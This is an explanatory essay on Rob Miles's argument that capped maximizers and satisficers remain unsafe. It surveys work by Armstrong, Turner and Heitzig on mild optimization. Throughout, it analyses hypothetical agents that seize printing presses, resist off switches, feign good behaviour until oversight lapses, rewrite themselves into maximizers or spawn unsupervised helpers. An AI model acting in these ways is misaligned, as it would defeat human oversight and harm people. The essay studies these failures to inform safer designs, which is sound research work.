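# Rob Miles's argument that satisficers are not a safe substitute for maximizers

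## The video's starting point: maximizers with and without a cap on their goal

*AI That Doesn't Try Too Hard: Maximizers and Satisficers* is a 2019 YouTube video by Robert Miles, a British science communicator who explains research on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Miles argues that the obvious ways of limiting how hard a powerful AI system pursues its goal fail to make it safe. He is responding to the proposal that engineers could avoid the danger of unlimited pursuit by building a system that stops when the result is good enough. He argues that an agent with a capped goal still pursues it as hard as it can, and that an agent that accepts any good-enough plan may accept a disastrous one.

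According to Liron Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Miles has a degree in computer science from the University of Nottingham and dropped out of a PhD in 2011 to explain AI safety. He found his first audience as a guest on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, and then started his own channel. A later video there covers quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the better actions in a trusted set.

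### The stamp collector

Miles's running example is a machine that collects stamps. He had presented it four years earlier in Computerphile's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2015), which is about the mistake of assuming that a general AI would think like a person. The computer scientist Nick Hay describes the design in *The Stamp Collecting Device*, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S* quotes the essential steps. The machine runs for one year and can send and receive data over the internet. For every possible sequence of messages, it uses an internal model of the world to predict how many stamps it would end up with. It then sends the sequence that leads to the most stamps.

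Hay imagines a reader asking whether the machine would be "satisfied with 170,000 stamps", but nothing in the design corresponds to being satisfied. The last step ranks 170,001 stamps above 170,000, and so on up, until the world is full of stamps.

Three terms describe the machine exactly. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number saying how much the agent prefers it; here the number is the count of stamps. Since no agent knows for sure what its actions will lead to, it has to judge plans by their *expected utility*, the average utility of a plan's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The philosopher Michael Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, writes this out for an act A with possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on:

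EU(A) = P(O₁|A) × U(O₁) + P(O₂|A) × U(O₂) + …

A plan with an even chance of 10 or 30 stamps therefore has an expected utility of 20. A *maximizer* is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected utility, so it would choose that gamble over a certain 19 stamps but not over a certain 21.

No real system works like this, because no computer could run through every possible sequence of actions. Miles acknowledges this in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions*, a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg dated 23 May 2021. He studies the ideal case because engineers use it as a target. The closer a real system comes to it, the more it shares the ideal system's problems.

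The main problem is what the utility function leaves out. Money, time, matter and energy are all limited, so an agent can nearly always get a little more of one thing by giving up some of another. A person would weigh both sides of such a trade, but the stamp collector would cut down a forest for one extra stamp because its utility function gives the forest no value. A more capable agent also finds more trades of this kind. Adding the forest to the utility function protects only the forest. Miles says in the interview that if a designer protects the 20 things that matter most to them, the 21st is still "fair game".

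*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives this worry a mathematical form. In its model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes that are too complex to write down, so the agent instead maximizes a proxy, an approximation of those preferences that depends only on outcomes. A humanoid robot that follows a randomly chosen policy will fall over and be useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen goal will rearrange the world to suit that goal, which is likely to be a catastrophe. A real proxy lies somewhere between a random goal and the right one. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed proxy leads a sufficiently capable agent to an outcome worse than a set safety threshold, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want.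 This result depends heavily on its conditions, above all the assumption that optimizing the wrong goal does far worse than acting at random. The paper also shows that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and produces something of value, which makes it easy to see why people look for an agent that doesn't try too hard.

### Putting a cap on the goal

The idea of settling for good enough goes back to Herbert Simon. In 1955 he described an agent that searches its options until it finds one that meets its aspiration level, the minimum it will accept (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, *Satisficing*, 2022). Simon meant this "satisficing" to describe how people actually choose when they have too little information and calculating power to work out the best option.

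The stamp collector has no such limits, so its designer must build in restraint to make it settle for less. An obvious first fix is to cap the utility function. The machine's utility could be min(stamps, 100), meaning the number of stamps or 100, whichever is smaller. Utility then rises with each stamp up to the hundredth and stays flat after that. The result is a *capped maximizer*, or bounded-utility maximizer. Artinger and colleagues list two elements in Simon's model, the aspiration level and the search. The cap supplies something like an aspiration level, but the machine doesn't search the way Simon describes, because it still compares all plans and picks the best one.

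Suppose first that the machine can predict the result of each plan with certainty. Every plan that ends with at least 100 stamps scores 100, whether it involves buying 100 stamps online or turning the planet into stamps, so the utility function gives no reason to choose one over another. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Miles makes the same point about a goal of having money in a bank account, capped at a million dollars. Hacking the bank, stealing and taking out a giant loan all reach the million, so the cap doesn't rule out any of them.

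The cap is still an improvement of sorts, because the disastrous plan now only ties with other plans instead of beating them. Which plan the machine chooses then depends on how it breaks ties, which the designer may never have thought about. A machine that tried short and simple plans first might well buy the stamps. Marklund and colleagues also need a tie-breaking rule in their model, and they use one that takes whichever result comes first in a fixed list, regardless of the designer's preferences. Their way of measuring information also shows how little a cap specifies. Picking out one whole number between 1 and 128 takes seven bits, which carry no information about forests or banks.

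Uncertainty makes matters worse because it breaks the ties, often in the wrong direction. Parcels get lost and sellers cheat, so a plan that will probably produce 100 stamps has an expected utility a little below 100, and a plan more likely to produce them has a slightly higher one. As Miles puts it, "there's no cap on the available certainty", so the capped machine maximizes the probability of having enough stamps rather than the number of stamps.

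Suppose an order for 100 stamps arrives with probability 0.99, and otherwise the machine gets none. The order's expected utility is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99. Now suppose an extreme plan to seize the world's printing presses and paper yields a trillion stamps with probability 0.9999, and otherwise none. Under the cap, a trillion stamps count as 100, so the plan's expected utility is 0.9999 × 100 = 99.99. That is 0.99 more than the order's, a difference of about one stamp. Without the cap, the difference would be nearly a trillion. A maximizer chooses the extreme plan in both cases, because it picks the option with the highest expected utility, however small the margin.

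The example favors Miles's argument because it gives the machine only two plans. The machine could also order 100 stamps from each of two unrelated sellers. If each order independently fails one time in a hundred, both fail one time in ten thousand, and the expected utility is 99.99, the same as for seizing the printing presses. A third order raises it to 99.9999, so a machine that overshoots its goal might do so harmlessly, by ordering 300 stamps.

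Ordinary measures eventually stop helping, though, because some failures would affect every order at once. If there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the machine's bank account is frozen and all its orders fail, no number of orders can raise the expected utility above 99.99. The maximizer will then prefer any plan that offers more certainty, however drastic. How far a capped maximizer goes therefore depends on how much certainty ordinary measures can provide in its environment, which the utility function does not determine.

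The machine doesn't stop when it reaches the target either. Suppose it appears to have 100 stamps but assigns a probability of 0.001 to having miscounted and owning only 99. Its expected utility is 99.999. Recounting with a method that catches nine such errors in ten, then buying any missing stamp, raises that to 99.9999. The gain is less than a thousandth of a stamp, but the machine still recounts because its utility function doesn't include the electricity used or the owner's patience. It then does a better recount for an even smaller gain. Miles describes a system that builds redundant machinery to check its total again and again. A designer could subtract penalties for using electricity, then metal, then land, but would then be back to listing everything that matters, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

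### Whether a capped maximizer is at least less dangerous

One viewer of the video accepted all this but made the good objection that a capped maximizer may still be much safer than an uncapped one, because taking over the world is complicated and could easily fail. People would resist, and they might threaten to destroy the stamps if an attempt failed. If a takeover is less certain to work than a modest plan, an agent that seeks only certainty of reaching its goal won't attempt it.

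If the extreme plan's chance of success drops from 0.9999 to 0.95, its capped expected utility falls to 95, below the 99 of a single order, so the capped machine buys its stamps. An uncapped machine facing the same choice compares 99 with 950 billion and attempts the takeover. With a trillion stamps at stake, it would prefer the takeover at any chance of success above about one in ten billion, while the capped machine would need a chance above 99%. The cap therefore makes a large difference for an agent too weak to be nearly sure of a takeover, and Miles's argument does not change that.

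However, a planner can combine the order and the takeover, which the objection treats as alternatives. It can order the stamps and attempt a takeover only if they fail to arrive. The table assumes that orders fail independently and that a takeover begun after a failed order still has a 95% chance of succeeding.

| Plan | Probability of at least 100 stamps | Expected utility, capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|
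| Takeover at once | 0.95 | 95 |
| One order | 0.99 | 99 |
| One order, then a takeover if it fails | 0.9995 | 99.95 |
| One order, then a second if it fails | 0.9999 | 99.99 |
| Two orders, then a takeover if both fail | 0.999995 | 99.9995 |
| Three orders, each placed if the last fails | 0.999999 | 99.9999 |

Takeover is a worse first move than a single order, but it can still serve as a backup if the order fails. Another order is always a better backup, as long as one is possible. If the account is frozen or the year is nearly over, takeover is the best move left, since a 95% chance of 100 stamps beats no chance. So the objection makes takeover the last resort instead of the first. With two orders to try first, the machine would resort to takeover only once in ten thousand runs. That is much better than an uncapped maximizer, though an owner might reasonably want a smaller chance of losing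 the world.

The same viewer pointed out that greater intelligence need not make the capped agent more dangerous, since it might improve the modest plan as much as the takeover, or make the machine more certain of its count. That is possible, but under the modest plan other people can still cancel the order or switch the machine off, however intelligent it becomes. A successful takeover removes that risk, so the takeover's reliability has more room to improve.

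Miles gives the example of a tea-making robot whose utility is one if there is a cup of tea on the desk and zero if there isn't, which already amounts to a cap. The robot still has a reason to resist its off switch, because it can't make tea once it is off. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Miles adds that a smarter robot might behave well while the switch works and stop behaving once the switch can no longer stop it. A capped stamp collector with a 95% chance of takeover today could likewise buy its stamps, keep quiet and wait for better odds.

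People can make a takeover less attractive to the machine by making the modest plan more reliable. If an owner hands over 100 stamps on request and fails only one time in ten thousand, a takeover needs a better than 99.99% chance of success to rank higher, up from 99%. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly proposes that developers consider satisfying an AI system's unintended preference when it is easy to satisfy, because refusing needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. The proposal's conditions include that nobody has caught the system behaving dangerously and that the concession does not risk giving it more ambitious aims. A capped goal suits this treatment far better than an uncapped one, since 100 stamps are cheap and no owner can supply an unlimited number. The owner must still be more reliable than a takeover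 would be, because the machine still ranks every plan and takes the top one. To remove that requirement, a designer has to change how the machine chooses, for instance by having it accept any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold.

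## Agents that accept any good-enough plan

An *expected-utility satisficer*, or satisficer for short, has a utility function U and a threshold t, and it accepts a plan p if EU(p) ≥ t. Once it finds such a plan, it has no reason to look for a better one.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose threshold is 9. It meets the threshold once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, because its expected utility is then 0.9 × 10 = 9. It does not go on to make more paperclips, as an uncapped maximizer would, or keep counting the ones it has, as a capped maximizer would.

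A capped maximizer limits the utility of each outcome before averaging, whereas a satisficer averages first and then compares the result with its threshold. A commenter on Armstrong's post showed why this matters with a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Its expected utility is 10, so the satisficer accepts it. A maximizer with utility capped at 9 gives the same gamble almost no value and would much rather have nine paperclips for certain.

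A designer can get both limits by giving a satisficer a capped utility function. *Mild optimization*, an article in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes an AI system whose task is to paint a car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, and it may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. The equivalent for the stamp collector is a utility of min(stamps, 100) and a threshold of 95. A single order has an expected utility of 99, so the machine can place it and stop. This improves on the capped maximizer because the machine doesn't need to recount its stamps to raise a score that is already high enough.

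### What the threshold leaves open

Drastic plans pass the same test. Seizing the world's printing presses with a 0.9999 chance of success scores 99.99. A takeover with a 95% chance of success scores exactly 95 and also passes, although a capped maximizer would reject it in favor of the order. Raising the threshold to 99 excludes the less reliable takeover but not the more reliable one. Any threshold low enough to accept the order also accepts every plan that scores higher.

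Safety therefore depends on which acceptable plan the machine picks, and the threshold rule doesn't determine that. The definition of a satisficer doesn't require it to make the minimum effort or disturb the world as little as possible, though Armstrong notes in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) that many people picture one that way. Armstrong had earlier illustrated the problem with an agent that can meet its threshold by pressing a button within a minute. It could meet the threshold by pressing the button and doing nothing else, or by first sending out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese and then pressing the button.

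One commenter on the 2015 post proposed completing the definition with a third part, the order in which the agent considers plans. The agent then takes the first plan that reaches the threshold, so anyone who knows the order can work out which plan it will choose. This restores the search that Herbert Simon included in his account of human satisficing. The commenter called a satisficer "well-behaved" if it considers plans in order of increasing effort and harm to others. To change the light in a room, such an agent would consider adjusting the curtains early on, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never reach that plan.

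This would make a satisficer much safer, but mostly because of the ordering. Someone has to supply a measure of harm, and the commenter acknowledged that the agent is then close to minimizing that measure subject to reaching the threshold. Effort alone is a poor substitute for harm. Another commenter pointed out that "make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" might take a powerful agent about the same effort, so it could choose whichever it found first.

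Adding more goals might narrow the choice instead. Humans care about hundreds of things, and a commenter on the 2011 post argued that an agent with a threshold for a large share of them would find it hard to neglect the rest, because the things people value tend to go together. Armstrong replied that an agent with two thresholds is still a satisficer. If it needs utility U₁ to exceed N₁ and utility U₂ to exceed N₂, a designer can define a single utility as the smaller of the two margins, min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂), and require its expected value to be above zero. This requirement is somewhat stricter than the original pair. Even so, the commenter is right that each extra requirement rules out some plans, but the designer again has to list what matters.

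Meeting a threshold can also require extreme measures. If sellers refuse to deal with the stamp collector, a takeover may be the only plan that still scores 95. A commenter on the 2015 post similarly argued that if an opponent trying to reduce a satisficer's utility pushed it below its threshold, the satisficer would use everything it had to get back above it. Armstrong agreed that this was behavior to avoid and suggested letting the threshold depend on how hard the goal turned out to be. He also wanted a limited satisficer not to effectively fight such an opponent or make large changes to the world for small gains. Neither property follows from having a threshold, so designers would have to build them in.

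### Becoming a maximizer, or building one

Armstrong's 2011 post concerns one acceptable plan in particular, and Miles takes up the same argument in his video. Suppose a satisficer can rewrite its own program. It could turn itself into a maximizer of the same utility function and leave the work to the maximizer. Armstrong argues that this is generally at least as good as remaining a satisficer. In symbols, for an agent A,

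E(U | A maximizes U) ≥ E(U | A satisfices U).

Expected utility is at least as high if A is a maximizer as it is if A is a satisficer. A satisficer with the same information and abilities will sometimes make a different decision from a maximizer, and doing so cannot increase expected utility. So if remaining a satisficer is good enough, becoming a maximizer is too.

Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer. Designers could try to create that situation. If inspectors switched off every maximizer they found, becoming a maximizer would lower the agent's expected utility, perhaps below the threshold. The size of the drop would depend on how likely the agent thought the inspectors were to notice the change.

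Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) explains why a satisficer may always choose as a maximizer would, but not the reverse. A maximizer picks plan p over plan q when EU(p) > EU(q). If q reaches the satisficer's threshold, p does too, so the satisficer may pick either plan, while the maximizer cannot pick q.

Even if the agent can't edit its own code, it could build a separate maximizer. One commenter on the 2011 post considered this the more serious danger. A simple way to reach a threshold is often to create "minions" that gather as many resources as they can, and these may continue unsupervised after the satisficer has reached its threshold. Another commenter mentioned a paperclip factory that copies itself, which would be very dangerous even though it is nothing like a maximizer.

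The change might also be much smaller than a new program. According to *Mild optimization*, at many steps in an agent's thinking, taking the best option on a list is as easy as taking a random good one. The article calls satisficing "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable", meaning that a satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing and build another satisficer, but it can also approve of other ways, including maximizing.

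Armstrong's argument also assumes that a satisficer can easily turn itself into a maximizer. He argues that if its strategy is complicated, rewriting itself may be simpler than carrying the strategy out. That could well be true when the goal is difficult and the agent already knows how to improve itself. It is much less convincing for the stamp collector, whose strategy is to place an order. An agent that considered simple plans first would probably buy the stamps long before it considered redesigning itself.

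After conversion, the agent becomes the original stamp collector if its utility function counts every stamp, or the capped maximizer if the function stops counting at 100.

### From "can" to "will"

The argument so far shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer. The title of Armstrong's post makes a stronger claim, that a satisficer wants to become one, which suggests a preference. BruceyB, a commenter on the post, gave an admittedly contrived case in which becoming a maximizer is the only plan the satisficer would accept.

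Sally the Satisficer, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. It opens with a coin toss. If Sally loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take a prize of 9 or turn it down for a prize of 10. As a satisficer, Sally would take the 9, because it meets her threshold. Her expected utility before the toss is therefore

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is too low. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and take the 10, so if she becomes one, her expected utility is

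½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

That is exactly good enough, so she rewrites herself.

The example assumes that Sally takes the first acceptable prize. Even if she chose between the two prizes at random, her expected utility would be only 8.75, so she would still need to rewrite herself. This happens because Sally judges each decision separately. Accepting the 9 is good enough once she has won the toss, but a plan that includes accepting it is not good enough before the toss.

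Several commenters saw that Sally could avoid the problem by choosing a whole strategy at the start and sticking to it. The strategy "turn down the first prize" has an expected utility of 9, and she can follow it without changing her program. Armstrong accepted this but pointed out that Sally would then be acting like a maximizer. He added that an agent unable to work out all the right strategies in advance might still rewrite itself as a precaution. But a satisficer that plans ahead has to act like a maximizer only when nothing less will reach its threshold. If Sally's threshold were 8.5, accepting the 9 would also pass, and she could follow either strategy.

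In the opposite case, the agent is already above its threshold. A commenter objected that such an agent has no incentive to become a maximizer, because it has nothing to gain by its own standard. That seems right, and it applies to the stamp collector once its order is on the way. Armstrong answered that conversion would be acceptable in itself, while staying a satisficer might not always be. If it always were, the agent would never get anything done. This shows that an agent below its threshold has to do something, and that conversion may be one of its options, but not that an agent above its threshold has a reason to convert.

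Designers might try to keep the agent satisfied by requiring it to keep its expected utility above the threshold in future. Armstrong tried to define such an agent but did not succeed. The agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it was satisfied, because its estimate could never fall without new information.

A viewer of Miles's video asked why an agent that can edit itself would maximize at all, when it could set its expected utility to the highest number its computer can store. The answer depends on how the agent scores its plans. If it predicts how many stamps each plan will produce, it will reject editing the number, because that produces no stamps. If it predicts what its utility reading will be, editing is easily good enough and takes very little work. The resulting agent would be useless as a stamp collector, but it would have little reason to take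 over the world. A maximizer that had edited its reading might still go to great lengths to keep anyone from changing it back, whereas a satisficer would need only enough confidence that nobody would.

### Turner's result on seeking power

In 2021 Alex Turner, a researcher at Oregon State University, argued that satisficers tend to seek power, meaning positions from which they can bring about many different outcomes. That would be a separate reason to distrust them, even if they never build or become maximizers. He and Prasad Tadepalli published a general version of the argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

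Suppose a satisficer must choose between two options. Option A, such as letting people switch it off, leads to one outcome. Option B, such as staying on, lets it choose among three others. If only one of the four outcomes is good enough, the satisficer chooses A when A leads to that outcome, and B in the other three cases. Three of the four possible goals therefore require B, even though nobody gave the agent a desire for power.

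This is an example of *retargetability*. A way of choosing is retargetable from A to B if, whenever it favors A, swapping the utilities of some outcomes would make it favor B. Here there are three such swaps, one for each outcome behind B. Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that picks uniformly at random from the plans that reach its threshold. They prove that if B contains n copies of A, the rearrangements of any utility function that make B the more likely choice outnumber those that make A more likely by at least n to one, not counting ties.

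Lowering the threshold so that more outcomes are good enough doesn't help, as the next table shows for the same four outcomes.

| Good-enough outcomes | Ways of placing them | B likelier | A and B equally likely | A likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the chance of choosing B averages three quarters over all the placements, the same as for a maximizer. The theorem covers any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available plans, even one that tries to do as badly as possible. On this account, choosing by expected utility alone contributes more to the danger than trying too hard does.

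The result rests on assumptions that may not hold for a real satisficer. One is that the agent picks an outcome at random and can bring it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that considers the curtains before the satellite isn't picking at random. If its search favors modest plans strongly enough, swapping utilities may not move it from A to B, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

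Another assumption is symmetry, meaning that B must contain copies of what A offers as well as lead to more outcomes. Suppose A leads to one outcome for certain, while B offers only 70-30 gambles between two others, with either one as the likelier. One of the three outcomes is worth 10, the other two are worth nothing, and the threshold is 9. B's gambles have an expected value of at most 7, so the satisficer never chooses B, whichever outcome is the good one. Real attempts to gain power are often gambles of this kind, and the viewer raised much the same objection about the capped maximizer. A capable enough agent might improve the odds and restore the symmetry.

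Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better learning algorithms are easier to retarget, using the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with many rooms. DQN, an older algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so changing its reward can't send it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores the whole level can pursue goals in any room, and most of those goals require leaving the first room. They expect something similar in the real world once AI systems are competent enough to gain power.

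Finally, the theorem counts rearrangements of a utility function without showing that designers are equally likely to end up with each of them. A designer who wants 100 stamps and a working off switch is trying to put the good-enough outcomes behind A, so we can't infer how often designers will get this wrong from the number of rearrangements that do.

Turner later became much more critical of this kind of reasoning. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) includes both this paper and an earlier one on maximizers among his "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets the thousands of hours he spent on power-seeking theorems. He objects that counting possible systems doesn't predict which one training will produce. He cites neural networks trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most other sums wrong, yet the trained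 networks learn to add. By the same reasoning, a large number of possible power-seeking systems is little evidence that training will produce one. He still worries about people deliberately turning AI systems into agents and giving them large-scale projects.

This criticism does more to weaken the claim that the theorem applies to trained AI systems than to show that satisficers are safe. A satisficer chooses by expected utility because its designer built it that way, so the theorem still applies if it also picks at random and the symmetry holds. The criticism also doesn't affect Armstrong's simpler point that a minimum score can never exclude the highest-scoring plan. To exclude that plan by its score, a designer would also have to set a maximum.

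## Agents that aim for a range instead of a minimum

Armstrong's 2017 post describes an agent with both limits, the *doubly bounded satisficer*. It accepts a plan p only if the plan's expected utility lies between a lower threshold t₁ and an upper threshold t₂:

t₁ ≤ EU(p) ≤ t₂.

The upper threshold weakens Armstrong's earlier argument. A satisficer can accept becoming a maximizer because a maximizer scores at least as well, but an agent that aims for a range has a reason to refuse, since a maximizer's score could be too high.

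Suppose the stamp collector accepts plans with an expected utility from 90 to 110, where utility is the number of stamps, with no cap. The table compares this range with a minimum of 90, assuming no plan yields more stamps than seizing the printing presses.

| Plan | Expected stamps | Minimum of 90 | Range of 90 to 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 100 stamps, with a 0.99 chance that they arrive | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |
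| Seize the presses and print a trillion stamps, with a 0.9999 chance of success | 999.9 billion | Accepts | Rejects |
| Become a maximizer | 999.9 billion | Accepts | Rejects |
| Seize the presses, print exactly 100 stamps and stop, with a 0.9999 chance of success | 99.99 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Become a maximizer with a probability of one in ten billion, and otherwise do nothing | 99.99 | Accepts | Accepts |

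The range rules out printing a trillion stamps or becoming an agent that would. But the agent could still seize the presses if it stops at 100, because the range limits only the number of stamps. It could also take a tiny chance of becoming a maximizer, since a rare outcome with an enormous number of stamps and many outcomes with none can average about 100.

The protection also depends on a maximizer overshooting the range. If the world had only 105 stamps left and nobody could print more, a maximizer would collect at most 105, so becoming one would again be acceptable to the agent.

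### Heitzig's reply to Miles

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project that designs *aspiration-based agents*. The task of such an agent is to bring the expected value of some quantity into a given range, without maximizing anything. One of the project's examples is a system that manages the climate by keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing world GDP. A satisficer stops at a certain amount of something even though more would still count as better. An aspiration-based agent doesn't need a scale on which more is better, so it can be given a target range for temperature.

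A reader of Heitzig's forum post *My lab's small AI safety agenda* commented that Miles's videos had changed their mind about non-maximizing agents. Heitzig replied that Miles, if he understood him correctly, takes satisficing to mean maximizing the probability of meeting some constraint, which is still maximization. SatisfIA's agents only have to bring an expected value into a range. The user also specifies a probability of success well below 100%, which Heitzig says is meant to stop the task from turning back into optimization "through the backdoor".

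Heitzig's description fits Miles's capped maximizer better than his satisficer, because the capped maximizer is the one that tries to make success certain. Heitzig's reply works well for that machine. If the stamp collector's task is to have at least 100 stamps with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99, a single order is enough, and the machine has no reason to recount its stamps. The reply is weaker against Miles's complaint that the satisficer may accept a dangerous plan. The range excludes a takeover with a 0.9999 chance of success but still allows one with a 0.95 chance.

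The upper limit can also make the machine avoid a method because it is too reliable. If an owner offers to hand over the stamps and fails only one time in ten thousand, the machine can stay within its range only by sometimes not asking. This is a minor drawback, since the machine has no use for the extra certainty, though customers would find the behavior strange.

### How an aspiration-based agent chooses its actions

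An agent can hit any feasible target on average by tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide whether to maximize or minimize the quantity. This method is simple but terrible. The 2024 SatisfIA post *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the example of an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

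The post's own algorithm tries to avoid such extremes. The agent first works backward from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from each situation and with each action. It then repeats these steps until the task ends:

1. It gives each available action a target. This is the current target if the action can still achieve it, and otherwise the nearest value the action can achieve.
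2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one, and one whose target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make their two targets average out to the current one.
4. It acts, observes the result, and sets a new target at the same relative position in the range it can now reach.

In the post's example, a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay home and get none. It can also walk to the market, which always gets it there before closing time, or take public transportation, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it buys either three apples or six. The expected total is therefore 0 if it stays home, between 2 and 4 if it takes public transportation, and between 3 and 6 if it walks.

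Since 2.5 lies within the range for the bus, the robot can simply take the bus. Its target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if it reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It hits that target by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. The expected total for the whole trip is

2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5.

The robot could also choose between walking and staying home. Walking can't bring in fewer than three apples on average, so the target for walking is 3, while the target for staying home is 0. The robot walks with probability 5/6 and then buys three apples, which again gives an average of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. In any one week it brings home either three apples or none, but a household that uses it every week will get about the right number over time.

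The post proves that this method always achieves the target in expectation if the target is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct. Carrying the target forward also solves the problem of Sally the Satisficer, who had to rewrite herself because she judged each decision separately. Before the coin toss, Sally's possible expected totals run from 8.5 to 9, so her target of 9 is the highest of these. If she wins, the range becomes 9 to 10 and her new target is 10. She turns down the first prize and takes the second without becoming a maximizer.

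The algorithm doesn't remove all extreme behavior. When an action can't achieve the current target, that action's target moves to the end of its range, and from then on the agent behaves exactly like a maximizer or a minimizer. The robot that walks to the market with a target of 3 has to buy as few apples as possible. This is harmless with apples but might not be with the climate. The post suggests calculating the ranges from two less extreme plans instead of the most extreme ones.

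### Using the remaining freedom to make the agent safer

A maximizer usually has one best plan or a few equally good ones, whereas many plans can meet an aspiration. The robot's two plans have the same average but different variances. By bus, it gets no apples a third of the time, three half the time and six a sixth of the time, for a variance of 4.25. Choosing between walking and staying home has a variance of only 1.25. A designer who wants steady supplies can have the robot favor the second plan without changing its target.

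*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. A user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score. The paper proves that its algorithm meets any feasible aspiration, as long as every mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable.

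It also proposes ways to choose among the plans that qualify. One is to stay close to a default way of acting, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. Another is to avoid situations with a high "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. If each of n actions leads with certainty to a different final outcome, the disordering potential is log n, so it rises with the number of outcomes the agent can reach. This criterion therefore favors plans that avoid the positions of power that worried Turner. His theorem with Tadepalli also covers only agents that choose by expected utility alone, so it does not apply to an agent that uses this criterion.

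Choosing good criteria is difficult, however, because rules that sound moderate can still lead to extreme actions. Suppose an agent must have fourteen apples after a week and can pick or eat at most six a day. If it tries to keep its remaining target near the middle of what is still possible, it picks the maximum of six apples on each of the first two days. If it tries to keep each day's change small, it does nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth, and then has to pick six on each of the last two.

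Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any safety score. They suggest choosing actions at random, with lower probability for those with worse scores, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This seems sensible, since strict minimization would again mean optimizing an imperfect proxy. But they prove only that the agent meets its aspiration, and the safety criteria remain heuristics.

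### Objections to giving up maximization

The reader who recommended Miles's videos doubted that an agent could avoid maximizing at all. The argument is that if an agent is consistent enough not to lose out by trading in circles, some utility function describes its goal, so it makes more sense to ask what the agent maximizes than whether it maximizes anything.

Heitzig calls the mathematical part of this trivial. For any program that returns an output P(x) for each input x, one can define a function f(x, y) that equals 1 if y = P(x) and 0 otherwise. The program's output always maximizes f, but only because someone constructed f afterward to match the program. Heitzig is concerned with agents that start from a function and search for the action that maximizes it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) similarly defines an optimizer by the algorithm it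 runs internally rather than by its outward behavior.

How an agent chooses matters little unless it affects how dangerous the agent's behavior is. Any program can be described as maximizing a function that assigns 1 to whatever it does, but that description gives no reason to expect a takeover. The apple robot also doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximizer with preferences about apples. It accepts a 5/6 chance of three apples but would reject either three apples for certain or none for certain. An expected-utility maximizer can't prefer a gamble to both of its possible results, because the gamble's expected utility always lies between theirs. Someone might exploit an agent with such preferences through a series of trades, but Heitzig notes that this works only if the agent always acts on its preferences like an automaton.

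Seth Herd, another commenter, thought Heitzig was worrying about the wrong thing. He saw the danger as any highly competent agent whose goals don't match ours, whether or not it maximizes. In his view, a world that is 10% paperclips and otherwise full of other things we don't care about is no better than one made entirely of paperclips. He added that gaining power helps with almost any goal, including a limited one.

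Heitzig answered that people might survive if an agent turned 10% of the world into paperclips, but not if it used everything. He agreed that power is useful for many goals but had yet to see a formal argument that non-maximizers would seek it as often as maximizers. He also doubted that anyone could eliminate mismatched goals, since people disagree and no AI system can match everyone's goals. He considered avoiding maximization necessary but not sufficient for safety.

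Herd and Heitzig ended up with fairly similar views. Herd conceded that an agent told to make a billion paperclips "wouldn't be nearly as dangerous" as one with an unlimited goal, though it might still eliminate humanity to improve its odds. Heitzig's limit on the probability of success removes that motive when ordinary methods are already reliable enough. It doesn't help if the range is harmful. For example, a range of one to two trillion stamps would be about as bad as no limit.

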